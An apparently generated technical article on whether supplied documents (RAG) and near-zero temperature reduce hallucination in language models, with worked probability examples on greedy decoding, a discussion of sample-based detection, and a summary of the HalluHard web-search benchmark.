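# Retrieved documents and near-zero temperature as remedies for hallucination in language models

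## How supplied documents and low temperature are meant to prevent invented answers

A large language model answers questions and writes prose by predicting how a text continues, based on patterns in a very large body of training text. Some of what it states as fact is false or has no support in the documents its user supplied. Both faults are usually called hallucination. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers using the company's Claude models, defines it as output that is "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context". To try to prevent it, developers often give the model documents and tell it to answer only from those. They also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, at or near zero.

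A typical use is a company assistant that answers staff questions from the employee handbook. Microsoft's *Get started* takes developers through building one for a fictional firm, Contoso Electronics, whose files include a handbook and an overview of benefits. An employee types "What happens in a performance review?" The program searches the files, puts the passages that fit into the model's input, and returns a short answer: the supervisor discusses the past year, the employee can talk about goals, and a written summary follows. A number in the text links to the source. (Microsoft also offers a ready-made template, Microsoft's *Internal Policy Q&A*, which does much the same with a firm's own policy documents.)

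Microsoft's companion tutorial, *Get started with evaluating answers in a chat app in Python*, includes the instruction to the model: "If there isn't enough information below, say you don't know." The model must also name a source for each fact. Microsoft sets the temperature in this sample at 0.3, so a firm following the advice to use a near-zero temperature would lower it further.

The same tutorial has developers run a deliberately bad version for comparison, with the instruction "You will be given sources but you should IGNORE them" and a temperature of 0.9. Because the instruction and the temperature change at once, developers can't tell how much each contributed to any difference in the answers. The two act at different points in the process of producing an answer.

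### Tokens and parametric memory

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it processes the context, which consists of the question, any documents, and the answer so far. It uses this context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

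Nothing in this cycle checks a statement against the world, and training does not add such a check. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that training rewards "statistically probable continuations rather than per-instance factual accuracy". The probable continuation is often true, which is why these systems are useful.

A model's parametric memory is what it can state without any document. The name comes from the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, where this knowledge is stored. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave a small model called BART the opening words "The Sun" and no documents. BART completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*, which showed that the title was stored in its parameters.

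The same process also produces invented answers, which look no different from correct ones. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a reply in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, described Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, as a former Go champion working at Google DeepMind. The reply also listed conferences and awards in convincing detail.

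### From the handbook to the answer

Supplying documents is meant to let a model read the answer instead of recalling it. If the passage about performance reviews is in the context, the model doesn't have to reconstruct a plausible review procedure from the thousands in its training data. Lewis and colleagues argued that basing the output on real text makes a model hallucinate less, and that people can inspect and correct a collection of documents more easily than a model's parameters. Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude explicitly to use the provided documents and not its general knowledge. It also says that giving Claude permission to say "I don't know" can "drastically reduce false information".

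A whole handbook may fit in the prompt, but a larger collection will not. The standard solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the collection for passages that fit the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Lewis and colleagues introduced the name and the method in 2020, when they joined BART to a searchable index of Wikipedia. A year later, Shuster and colleagues reported that retrieval cut the share of chatbot replies with some factual error or mix-up from 68.2% to between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the design. Researchers from their own laboratory rated 100 replies per model.

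Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks. Lewis and colleagues, for example, cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A second model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) write in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* that chunks that are too small leave some questions unanswerable, while chunks that are too long add noise to the answers.

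Retrieval systems split documents into chunks, and a split in the wrong place can keep a fact from reaching the model. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system of the kind companies use and catalogued its mistakes in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. One question asked what platform a firm called Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The sentence saying that it was an online booking platform fell just outside the chunk the model received, and the model answered that the platform "is not specified".

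When a question arrives, the software also computes an embedding for it and fetches the chunks with the closest embeddings. This search can miss relevant chunks. Leung and colleagues' system failed to fetch the passage explaining why the Philippines is prone to typhoons because it referred only to "the country". A question about two companies' financing brought back chunks about only one of them, and the model then described that company's purchase of a film studio as if it were fundraising.

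Many systems add a ranking step, in which another model reorders the fetched chunks and only the top few go forward. Here the right passage can be found and then thrown away. Leung and colleagues asked which of two defendants had the longer sentence, H. Price or G. Torres. Price had eight years and Torres four, but the chunk about Price ranked below the cut-off. The model answered that Torres's sentence was longer, and noted in the same breath that the context did not mention Price's. Microsoft's handbook assistant gives a milder case: with the ranker switched off, the answer about performance reviews no longer mentions the employee's chance to discuss goals for the coming year. (At a temperature above zero, some of that difference may be luck.)

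The surviving chunks go into the prompt next to the question, and someone has to choose how many to include. Microsoft's sample uses three by default. The company warns that a larger number is likelier to include the answer but can leave the model "lost in the middle", overlooking material halfway through a long input. Shuster and colleagues found early on that, in their best design, going from five documents to 25 raised the share of hallucinated replies from 7.9% to 19.8%. Irrelevant chunks can also lead the model to make false connections. In tests by Leung and colleagues, passages that happened to mention New York led the model to say that a company was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, although the documents did not give its exchange.

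An instruction to use only these passages follows, but it is just more text in the context. It makes answers drawn from the passages more probable, as well as "I don't know", but the model can still draw on its parametric memory, and nothing in the software blocks unsupported tokens. Leung and colleagues describe a patient whose hospital file recorded good health before the present symptoms. When asked for the medical history, the model gave Parkinson's disease with tremors.

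Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. It can still misread what it cites. In one case, a model added two figures from the passages and reported that a firm had cut its liabilities by $50 million, when the correct figure was $30 million. A reader can catch such an error by opening the citation. Automatic checks may be weaker than they sound. For example, the citation score in Microsoft's evaluation tutorial records only whether the answer came back in the requested format. Anthropic suggests a stricter routine in which the model, after drafting, looks for a quotation to support each claim and withdraws any claim without one.

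Leung and colleagues tested a system on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and an automatic grader marked 832 of its answers (27%) as incorrect. The researchers checked 406 of these answers by hand, confirmed 377 as errors, and traced each error to the earliest stage at fault. They attributed 161 to the search, 93 to the model's own writing, 77 to the splitting and 46 to the ranking. Three quarters of the errors therefore began before the model started writing its answer. These proportions come from one system, which its builders deliberately left untuned, and a better system would have a different mix.

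They then improved how documents were split into chunks and passed more chunks to the model, and the number of errors fell from 832 to 534. All of the drop came from the earlier stages, while errors that their automatic classifier assigned to the writing stage rose from 272 to 288. The classifier agreed with human annotators on the stage only 57.8% of the time, so the small rise means little, but there is no sign that better passages stopped the model from misreading them.

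### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world. The two usually go together when the documents are good, and they are easy to confuse. Microsoft's evaluation tutorial conflates them when it defines a response as grounded "if it's factually accurate and reflects reality". An assistant that repeats an error in the supplied documents would fail that test even though it did what its instructions require.

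Shuster and colleagues give an example of a chatbot answer about the footballer Thierry Henry that was faithful to its source but false. Without retrieval, BART gave Henry's year of birth as 1931 and said he had played for England's youth teams, though he is French. With retrieval, a version of the same model correctly gave the year as 1977 and added that Henry was the current manager of the club Monaco. The copy of Wikipedia in the index supported this, but Henry had since left the job.

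Lewis and colleagues measured how an outdated source affects answers. They listed 82 positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, such as the presidency of Peru, and asked their system who held each. With the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it named 68% of the 2018 office-holders correctly. With the 2016 copy, it named only 4% of them correctly. This shows an advantage of retrieval, since replacing the index updates the answers without retraining. But if nobody replaces the index, users get wrong answers with sources attached.

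The opposite case is a true answer that the documents don't support. Suppose an employee asks the handbook assistant whether 25 December is a public holiday in the United States, and no retrieved passage mentions it. The model correctly answers yes from parametric memory, but a checker who compares answers with the documents must mark this one as unsupported. On a standard set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained it, though some of those passages may have held useful clues. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy out text, but it is a fault for a firm that wants answers only from its own policy. *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering* (Rakin, Shibly and colleagues, 2024) discusses statements that are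 factually correct but don't match the retrieved text as part of the hallucination problem.

The instruction to answer from the documents is meant to keep the model's answers faithful to them. A faithful answer is guaranteed to be true only if the documents are correct and up to date, and Lewis and colleagues conceded at the outset that no outside source, including Wikipedia, is likely to be entirely factual.

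### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature acts later, at the moment when the software turns the model's scores into probabilities. Write z_i for the score of token i and T for the temperature. The probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the scores pass through unchanged. A higher T flattens the distribution and gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, while a lower T sharpens it in favour of the leaders. The effect is strong. Take a token that is a tenth as probable as the leading one at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it is a hundredth as probable, and at Microsoft's 0.3 about one two-thousandth.

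At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips random sampling and always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The ranking of tokens by probability is the same at every temperature above zero, and greedy decoding picks the top token even if it begins a wrong answer.

A low temperature is meant to keep the model from drawing unlikely tokens. Each has a small probability, but there are many of them and an answer takes many draws, so the chance of drawing one adds up. One bad draw can also affect the rest of the answer, because the model conditions every later token on it. After a wrong year, for example, the rest of the sentence will tend to fit that year. With the handbook in the context, the most probable next token should be the one the handbook supports, and a low temperature keeps the model choosing that token.

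Cohere, a model maker, says in its documentation page *Temperature* that high temperature means "more randomness and less grounding", and that in a RAG system it can cause the model to use the supplied context incorrectly. Cohere still suggests 1 as a starting point for most people, and treats repetitive output as a sign that the setting is too low. OpenAI tells developers that for data extraction and truthful question answering "the temperature of 0 is best". *XGRAG* (2026), a paper on explaining the answers of RAG systems built on networks of linked facts, uses both remedies, setting the temperature to 0 to get factual output "based strictly on the provided context" and reduce the likelihood of hallucination.

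The evidence offered for using a low temperature is thin. *XGRAG* reports better scores at low temperature, but the scores measure how accurately the method explains an answer, and its tests cover only questions that the documents can answer. They cannot show whether a low temperature stops a model from inventing an answer when the documents do not contain one. The reasoning also has a gap. Greedy decoding is meant to make a model give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, but the model still draws on its parametric memory, so an answer can be repeatable without being based on the supplied documents.

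Zhou, Mulhem and Schwab (2025), in *TempPerturb-Eval*, observe that OpenAI and DeepSeek recommend temperatures for various tasks without documented support for the values. OpenAI also cautions that randomness is "not the same as" truthfulness. Freeman and colleagues at the heating and cooling firm Trane Technologies do not count temperature among the remedies for hallucination. They accept that a low setting makes answers vary less from run to run, but hold that it cannot repair missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model's parameters. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a large test in which models were given the documents, treats "just set temperature to zero" as conventional wisdom and disputes it.

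## A worked example: what lowering the temperature does to a wrong answer

An employee asks the handbook assistant whether unused leave carries over into the next year, and the model has to answer in one word. Suppose that at T = 1 it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. A token's probability at T = 1 is proportional to exp(z_i), so those two numbers are enough to work out what happens at any other temperature:

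p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / sum_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.84 for "Yes" and 0.16 for "No". At T = 0.2 the exponent is 5 and "Yes" reaches 0.99. Its odds, originally 7 to 3, are now 69 to 1. At T = 0 the software outputs "Yes" every time.

This calculation does not use the handbook's rule on leave. Going from T = 1 to T = 0 removes a 30% chance of a wrong answer if leave carries over, but a 30% chance of the right answer if it doesn't.

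### Many questions with one-step answers

A firm cares about the error rate over many questions. Suppose every question has two candidate answers, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the right answer is the more likely one on a share s of the questions. At T = 1 the model errs on 30% of those questions and on 70% of the others, so its error rate is 0.3s + 0.7(1 - s) = 0.7 - 0.4s. At T = 0 it errs on every question where the wrong answer is more likely and on no others, so its error rate is 1 - s.

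| Temperature | Probability of the leading answer | Errors if s = 0.8 | Errors if s = 0.5 | Errors if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 38% | 50% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 29% | 50% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 21% | 50% | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 70% |

Greedy decoding nearly halves the error rate of a model that usually gives the right answer the highest probability, but raises the error rate by 12 percentage points for a model that usually doesn't. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 produces most of this change, so "near zero" and "zero" hardly differ here.

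The case for greedy decoding is strong when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Then s is 0.7, and the error rate falls from 42% at T = 1 to 30% at T = 0. No other way of choosing does better, because a random choice's chance of being right is a weighted average of the candidates' chances, which can't exceed the largest of them. Aboulalaâ (2026) makes the same point using decision theory in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, where taking the most probable outcome is the rule that fits when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

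Good documents should strengthen this case by raising s, so on questions that the documents do answer, the two remedies help each other.

Sampling a single less probable token can make a right answer wrong. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, took 100 arithmetic word problems that a small Llama model had solved correctly with greedy decoding, and looked at the points where its most probable next token was a whole number. In one solution, the greedy token after "So the cleats cost" was 20, which led to the correct total of 115. When 30 replaced it, the model continued with "30 - 20 = 10" and arrived at 105. Because the test included only problems that greedy decoding got right, which amounts to setting s at 1, it could not show sampling correcting a wrong answer.

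The long tail of implausible tokens is another reason to lower the temperature. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, these tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, so a 500-token answer is practically certain to include at least one. But developers can also cut off the tail with top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.95. This leaves "Yes" at 0.7 and "No" at 0.3, so the tail alone is not much of a reason to set the temperature to zero.

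The case for greedy decoding relies on a weak assumption about calibration. Training pushes a model towards calibrated probabilities, but as Aboulalaâ stresses, these are probabilities that a token comes next, not that a statement is true. A popular misconception can be a very likely continuation. Further training on human preferences tends to make models overconfident even about the next token. We therefore can't read s off the model's own probabilities and have to get it by checking answers.

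### Greedy decoding and the most probable whole answer

Most answers run to more than one token, and here greedy decoding can fail even by the model's own probabilities. Suppose the employee asks when the company last revised its leave policy, and no retrieved passage gives a date. The model's probabilities for complete answers at T = 1 are:

- "The documents do not say": 0.40
- "It was last revised in March 2021": 0.25
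- "It was last revised in June 2022": 0.20
- "It was last revised in January 2023": 0.15

The model writes one token at a time, and the three invented answers share their opening words, so that opening has a probability of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60, against 0.40 for the abstention. Greedy decoding therefore starts with "It", continues to the date, and picks March 2021, which at that point has a probability of 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42. It gives March 2021 on every run, although the abstention is correct and is the most probable complete answer, at 0.40 against 0.25 for March 2021.

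The results get steadily worse as the temperature falls. The table compares ordinary temperature with a hypothetical alternative that applies the same exponent to the probabilities of complete answers.

| Temperature | Abstains, sharpening token by token | Abstains, sharpening complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | never | always |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ in general, and call it a common misconception that they are the same. Ordinary temperature adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a token and then applies the exponent. Sharpening complete answers applies the exponent to each possible continuation first and adds up afterwards, which favours a token with one very likely continuation over a token with several middling ones. Their example has one answer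 at 0.40 and two others at 0.25 that share a first token. With an exponent of 2 the weights of the two opening tokens are 0.160 and 0.250 under ordinary temperature, but 0.160 and 0.125 under the alternative, so the preference flips. (The printed probabilities add up to 0.90 instead of 1, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

The gap can be much larger than this. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), constructs two-token strings for which the two procedures almost never give the same output. One opening leads to a single likely ending, while the other is more probable overall but spreads its probability over many unlikely endings. Dates, names and case numbers fit the second pattern rather well. If the 0.60 in the leave-policy example were spread over 60 possible dates at 0.01 each, greedy decoding would still produce an invented date, even though an abstention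 would be 40 times as probable as any one of them.

None of this applies to the one-word answer about carrying over leave. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) includes a proof that the two procedures differ only by a factor reflecting what is likely to come later, and that they coincide on the final token. This answer is a single token, so there are no later tokens to take into account.

The general problem is older than chatbots. *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (2016) compares it to garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boats", where a natural reading of the opening words turns out to be wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a four-token example in which greedy search finds a sequence with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048, but choosing the second most likely token at the second step leads to a more probable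 sequence.

The leave-policy numbers are only an illustration, and how often this causes invented answers in practice depends on wording. Greedy decoding would have abstained if each invented answer had opened with a different word. If the model had split its 0.40 probability of abstaining between two phrasings, say "The documents do not say" and "I could not find a date" at 0.20 each, even a program that picks the most probable complete answer would have returned March 2021.

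Choosing the most probable complete answer isn't a simple fix either, because there are far too many possible answers to compare. Karan and Du approximate this choice by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and tending to keep rewrites that make the whole answer more probable. They report large gains on mathematics, coding and science questions. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that methods of this kind fail to reproduce the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computing.

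Aiming for the most probable text has problems too. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) recount in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of text generation methods, that an exact search for the most probable translation often returned an empty string. Each extra token multiplies the text's probability by a factor below 1, which favors short texts. Abstentions are usually short, so a program that searches for the most probable answer might abstain for that reason alone, even when the documents contain the answer.

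### How an early wrong token shapes the rest

Once the model has written "It was last revised in", it can effectively no longer abstain. The next token has to fit that opening, and greedy decoding never goes back to change it. If the answer continues, the model may add a reason for the March revision or a list of what changed, and those sentences will agree with the invented date.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then an explanation containing at least one false claim. When shown their mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models' parameters often contained the knowledge needed to avoid the false explanation, but the answer already given outweighed it.

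Errors also cluster in longer texts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often one follows a supported claim. The ratio rises from 1.28 to 2.85 as models get larger. This is partly because some topics are harder than others, but among answers containing both kinds of claim, where the model evidently knew something about the topic, the ratio still rises from 1.08 to 1.71. Freeman and colleagues describe the same pattern in industrial planning tasks, where a model that misreads one constraint early tends to get wrong everything that depends on it.

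A low temperature helps here only if the wrong token is unlikely. If it is the most likely token, greedy decoding selects it every time, and the rest of the answer supports it.

### Identical answers across runs

If the assistant answers "March 2021" twenty times in a row at T = 0, the runs amount to one piece of evidence, because the software takes the same top tokens each time, apart from small differences that occur for technical reasons. A tester may well mistake the repetition for evidence that the date comes from a document.

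Agreement between answers sampled at a higher temperature is stronger evidence that they are correct, because the answers had more room to vary, but they can still all be wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what they call self-consistent errors, in which the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further answers sampled at T = 0.5 all mean the same thing. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

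Models that write out their reasoning before answering show a related effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen models with reasoning switched on and off and nothing else changed. With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, but in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's rate of matching wrong answers rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The tests used mathematics and multiple-choice questions at T = 0.6, without documents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a handbook assistant. The increase is still a reason not to rely too heavily on agreement between a newer model's answers.

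### Detecting invention by comparing samples

Variation between answers does have a use, and a firm that fixes the temperature at zero gives it up. If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. Their method draws ten answers and groups those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

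H = -sum_c p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example about a bank's quarterly profit. If four answers out of five confirm an increase and one denies it, H is about 0.50. If all five agree, H is 0.

In the leave-policy example, H is about 1.32 at T = 1, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four groups. A program monitoring H would flag the question for human review. At T = 0, every sample is "March 2021" and H is 0, the same value the program would get for a fact the model had taken directly from the handbook.

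Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 at telling wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing exact wording instead of meaning scored 0.691. Farquhar and colleagues say the method catches only arbitrary errors and does not help when a model is consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues measured scores of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that vary. This result is almost true by definition, because they selected errors on which all samples agree, but it shows how completely the signal disappears. A second model may help more than extra samples from the first. A larger Llama model consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made self-consistent errors.

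A firm can use a low temperature for the answer that users see and still check it against varied samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) does this, generating the answer at 0.1 and the comparison samples at 1.0. This method requires several extra answers per question. Drawing the comparison samples at a low temperature too would weaken the check without reducing the computation. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations that looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

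Raising the temperature doesn't always bring the variation back. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) drew at least ten answers per question at T = 1 from four models, including GPT-5.4. All the samples meant the same thing in 39% of the hallucinated cases on a set of ambiguous questions, and in 99% on made-up financial texts full of similar names and nearby figures. The researchers also varied the temperature for a detector that combines sampled meanings with token probabilities. As T increased from 0.5 to 1.2, the detector's score rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on questions that require combining several facts, but fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on the ambiguous questions, presumably because many of the varied answers there were legitimate.

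### What experiments should find

The two-answer arithmetic gives a prediction for real tests. If the leading answer has probability q instead of 0.7, going from T = 1 to T = 0 changes the error rate by

(1 - q)(1 - 2s)

With q = 0.7 and s = 0.8, this is the 18-point fall in the table. With q = 0.95 the fall is 3 points, and with q = 0.99 it is about half a point. The BNY samples, in which even wrong answers were often identical all ten times, suggest that current models are often at the high end of that range. So the average effect of temperature should be small.

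Lowering the temperature should help some models and hurt others, and you can't tell which from a model's overall accuracy. Questions on which the model is already nearly certain contribute almost nothing to the change, so the direction depends on how often the right answer leads on the doubtful ones. Suppose a model is certain and right on 90% of questions. On the other 10%, the right answer leads with probability 0.7 three times in ten, and a wrong answer leads with probability 0.7 the rest of the time. Although this model is very accurate, greedy decoding lowers its accuracy by 1.2 points.

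When the documents don't answer a question, lowering the temperature should make the model abstain more often if its most probable first words lead to an abstention, and invent an answer more often if they lead to a date or a name.

Early figures are consistent with small effects in either direction. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that complete recall changed by at most 0.46 points between T = 0 and T = 1 for four models on 1,094 questions. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, T = 0 was the most accurate setting in 60% of the combinations tested, and a higher temperature was the most accurate in the other 40%.

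## The same models with and without web search: the HalluHard experiment

Supplying documents can change the rate of hallucination far more than changing the temperature does. In February 2026, Fan, Delsad, Flammarion and Andriushchenko tested the same models with and without web search on HalluHard, a benchmark of 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, hallucinated at an average rate of 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI released in December 2025, the rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2%.

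Web search is a looser form of retrieval than the one in the handbook assistant. The models search the public web, which nobody has vetted, and the vendor's search tool determines which pages they can read. The researchers also asked the models to cite their sources, which is less strict than requiring them to answer only from the retrieved pages.

### How the researchers scored an answer

Each conversation had three turns. The model answered the opening question, and then a second language model read the exchange and wrote the kind of follow-up that a practitioner or student might ask. It did the same again after the second answer. In the legal conversations, an instruction attached to every question required a citation at the end of each sentence that relied on an outside source. (The legal questions draw on an earlier test of commercial legal research tools.)

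A program extracted the cited claims and picked up to five at random from each answer. This limit keeps a model from improving its score by writing less. An automatic judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, then searched the web for each cited source and read it in full where it could, including PDF files. It checked whether the source existed exactly as cited and whether it supported everything the claim attributed to it.

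A wrong year or page number is enough to fail the first check, and partial support is enough to fail the second. The judge does not penalise a model for saying that it is unsure or needs to look something up. It also passes a claim if a technical problem keeps the judge from opening the source.

HalluHard therefore counts a claim as hallucinated when the source cited in the answer doesn't support it. This includes true statements attached to the wrong paper, so a hallucination rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the claims were false.

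For programming, the judge read whole answers instead of individual claims, because a function that looks invented may be defined a few lines earlier in the same answer. It looked for packages that don't exist, wrong installation instructions, and misused or non-existent functions. A single such error made the whole answer count as hallucinated. The headline averages therefore combine the share of hallucinated claims in the other three subjects with the share of hallucinated answers in programming.

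To limit the cost, the researchers scored only 500 of the 950 opening questions: 100 each in law, research and medicine, and all 200 in programming. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each of the first three subjects, and 600 programming answers per model. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, for example, produced only 1,267 claims in law.

Two people independently checked the claims in ten answers to research questions, and the judge agreed with them about 88% of the time. For legal questions, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of those about whether the source existed and 86% of those about whether it supported the claim. This reviewer could see the judge's verdicts, which probably made agreement more likely than in a blind check.

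The judge made mistakes in both directions. It rejected a real physics article from 1992 because the model had given the pages as 637–644 instead of the recorded 637–645. In another case, it accepted a legal rule that the human reviewer could not find in the cited opinion.

### Where search helped and where it did not

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
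|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search helped most in research and medicine, where both models had done very badly without it. Opus's hallucination rate fell by more than 54 percentage points in each of these subjects, and by about 12 in law, where it had been much lower to begin with. With search, its rate was roughly 30% in every subject.

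These effects are large for this benchmark. Moving from Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the family, to Opus 4.5 lowered the average hallucination rate from 79.5% to 60.0%, and adding search to Opus lowered it by more than that. For OpenAI's models, search lowered the rate slightly more than moving up a generation did. With reasoning off, GPT-5 averaged 71.8% and GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8%.

GPT-5.2-thinking had the lower rate of the two models without search but the higher rate with it, so a firm that chose a model for its document system based on a test without documents would have picked the wrong one here.

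With web search, the hallucination rate rose in two cases, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on programming and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on law. Neither rise is good evidence that search does harm. Even if all claims were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the programming one about one time in five and as large as the law one about one time in four. Such gaps are even more likely because claims in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together.

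GPT-5.2's legal results also varied with reasoning effort. Its rate without search was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The table uses the medium setting, which was the worst of the three, and a 2-point change looks small next to that spread.

Most of the rise for Opus on programming came from Elixir, where the share of faulty answers went from 23.3% to 32.0%. The share stayed at 30.0% in R and rose by two or three points in Python and Scala. GPT-5.2-thinking improved in all four languages, and its Python rate fell from 30.0% to 11.3%. It's fair to conclude that Opus got no measurable benefit from search on programming, but not that search is useless for programming in general.

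The comparison is also slightly imperfect because only the opening question is the same in both runs. The follow-up questions depend on the model's earlier answers, so a model with search may have faced easier or harder second and third questions than the same model without it.

The comparison is also limited to two models, Opus and GPT-5.2. The researchers tested Google's Gemini models only without search, because their judge could not open the links that Google's search service returned. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had no built-in search. The researchers left the search tools for Opus and GPT-5.2 at the vendors' default settings. A firm that controls its own search could get better or worse results, and the difference between the two models may be partly due to their search tools.

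### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can fail because the source does not exist or is cited with the wrong details (a reference failure), or because the source does not contain what the answer attributes to it (a content failure).

The legal rule that the judge wrongly accepted is an example of a content failure. The model cited the Zatarain's case, a real trademark dispute over the name "Fish-Fri", for a general rule about when puns and double meanings count as descriptive. The opinion discusses the phonetic spelling of the name, but the human reviewer found that the broader rule was the model's own generalisation. A lawyer who only checked that the case existed would have missed the error.

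On research questions, the researchers reported the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search removed about four fifths of the reference failures for both models. It removed 65% of the content failures for Opus and only 30% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

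The second column overlaps with the first. Under the judge's instructions for law, a claim with a bad reference automatically fails on content too, and the instructions for research questions are similar. Subtracting one column from the other therefore gives a rough figure for claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. For Opus, this share fell from about 45% of all claims to about 23%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, it barely changed, going from 45.7% to 45.2%.

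Among GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a real reference, the proportion that failed on content still dropped with search, from roughly 64% to 48%. But search also gave the model many more real references, and enough of the new ones failed to support their claims that the total for content failures stayed where it was.

Web search affects incorrect citations and misreported findings differently because avoiding them takes different amounts of reading. To cite a paper correctly, a model needs its title, authors and year, and a page of search results often shows all of these. Titles are also repeated in many places online. To report what the paper found, the model usually needs the full text, which may be available in only one place.

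The models often could not read the full text of the papers they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the researchers note that the models could not open PDF files directly from the links they retrieved. A model might therefore find the right paper, see the title and perhaps a summary, and fill in the details from parametric memory. The judge, which could open PDFs, would then compare those details with text the model had never seen.

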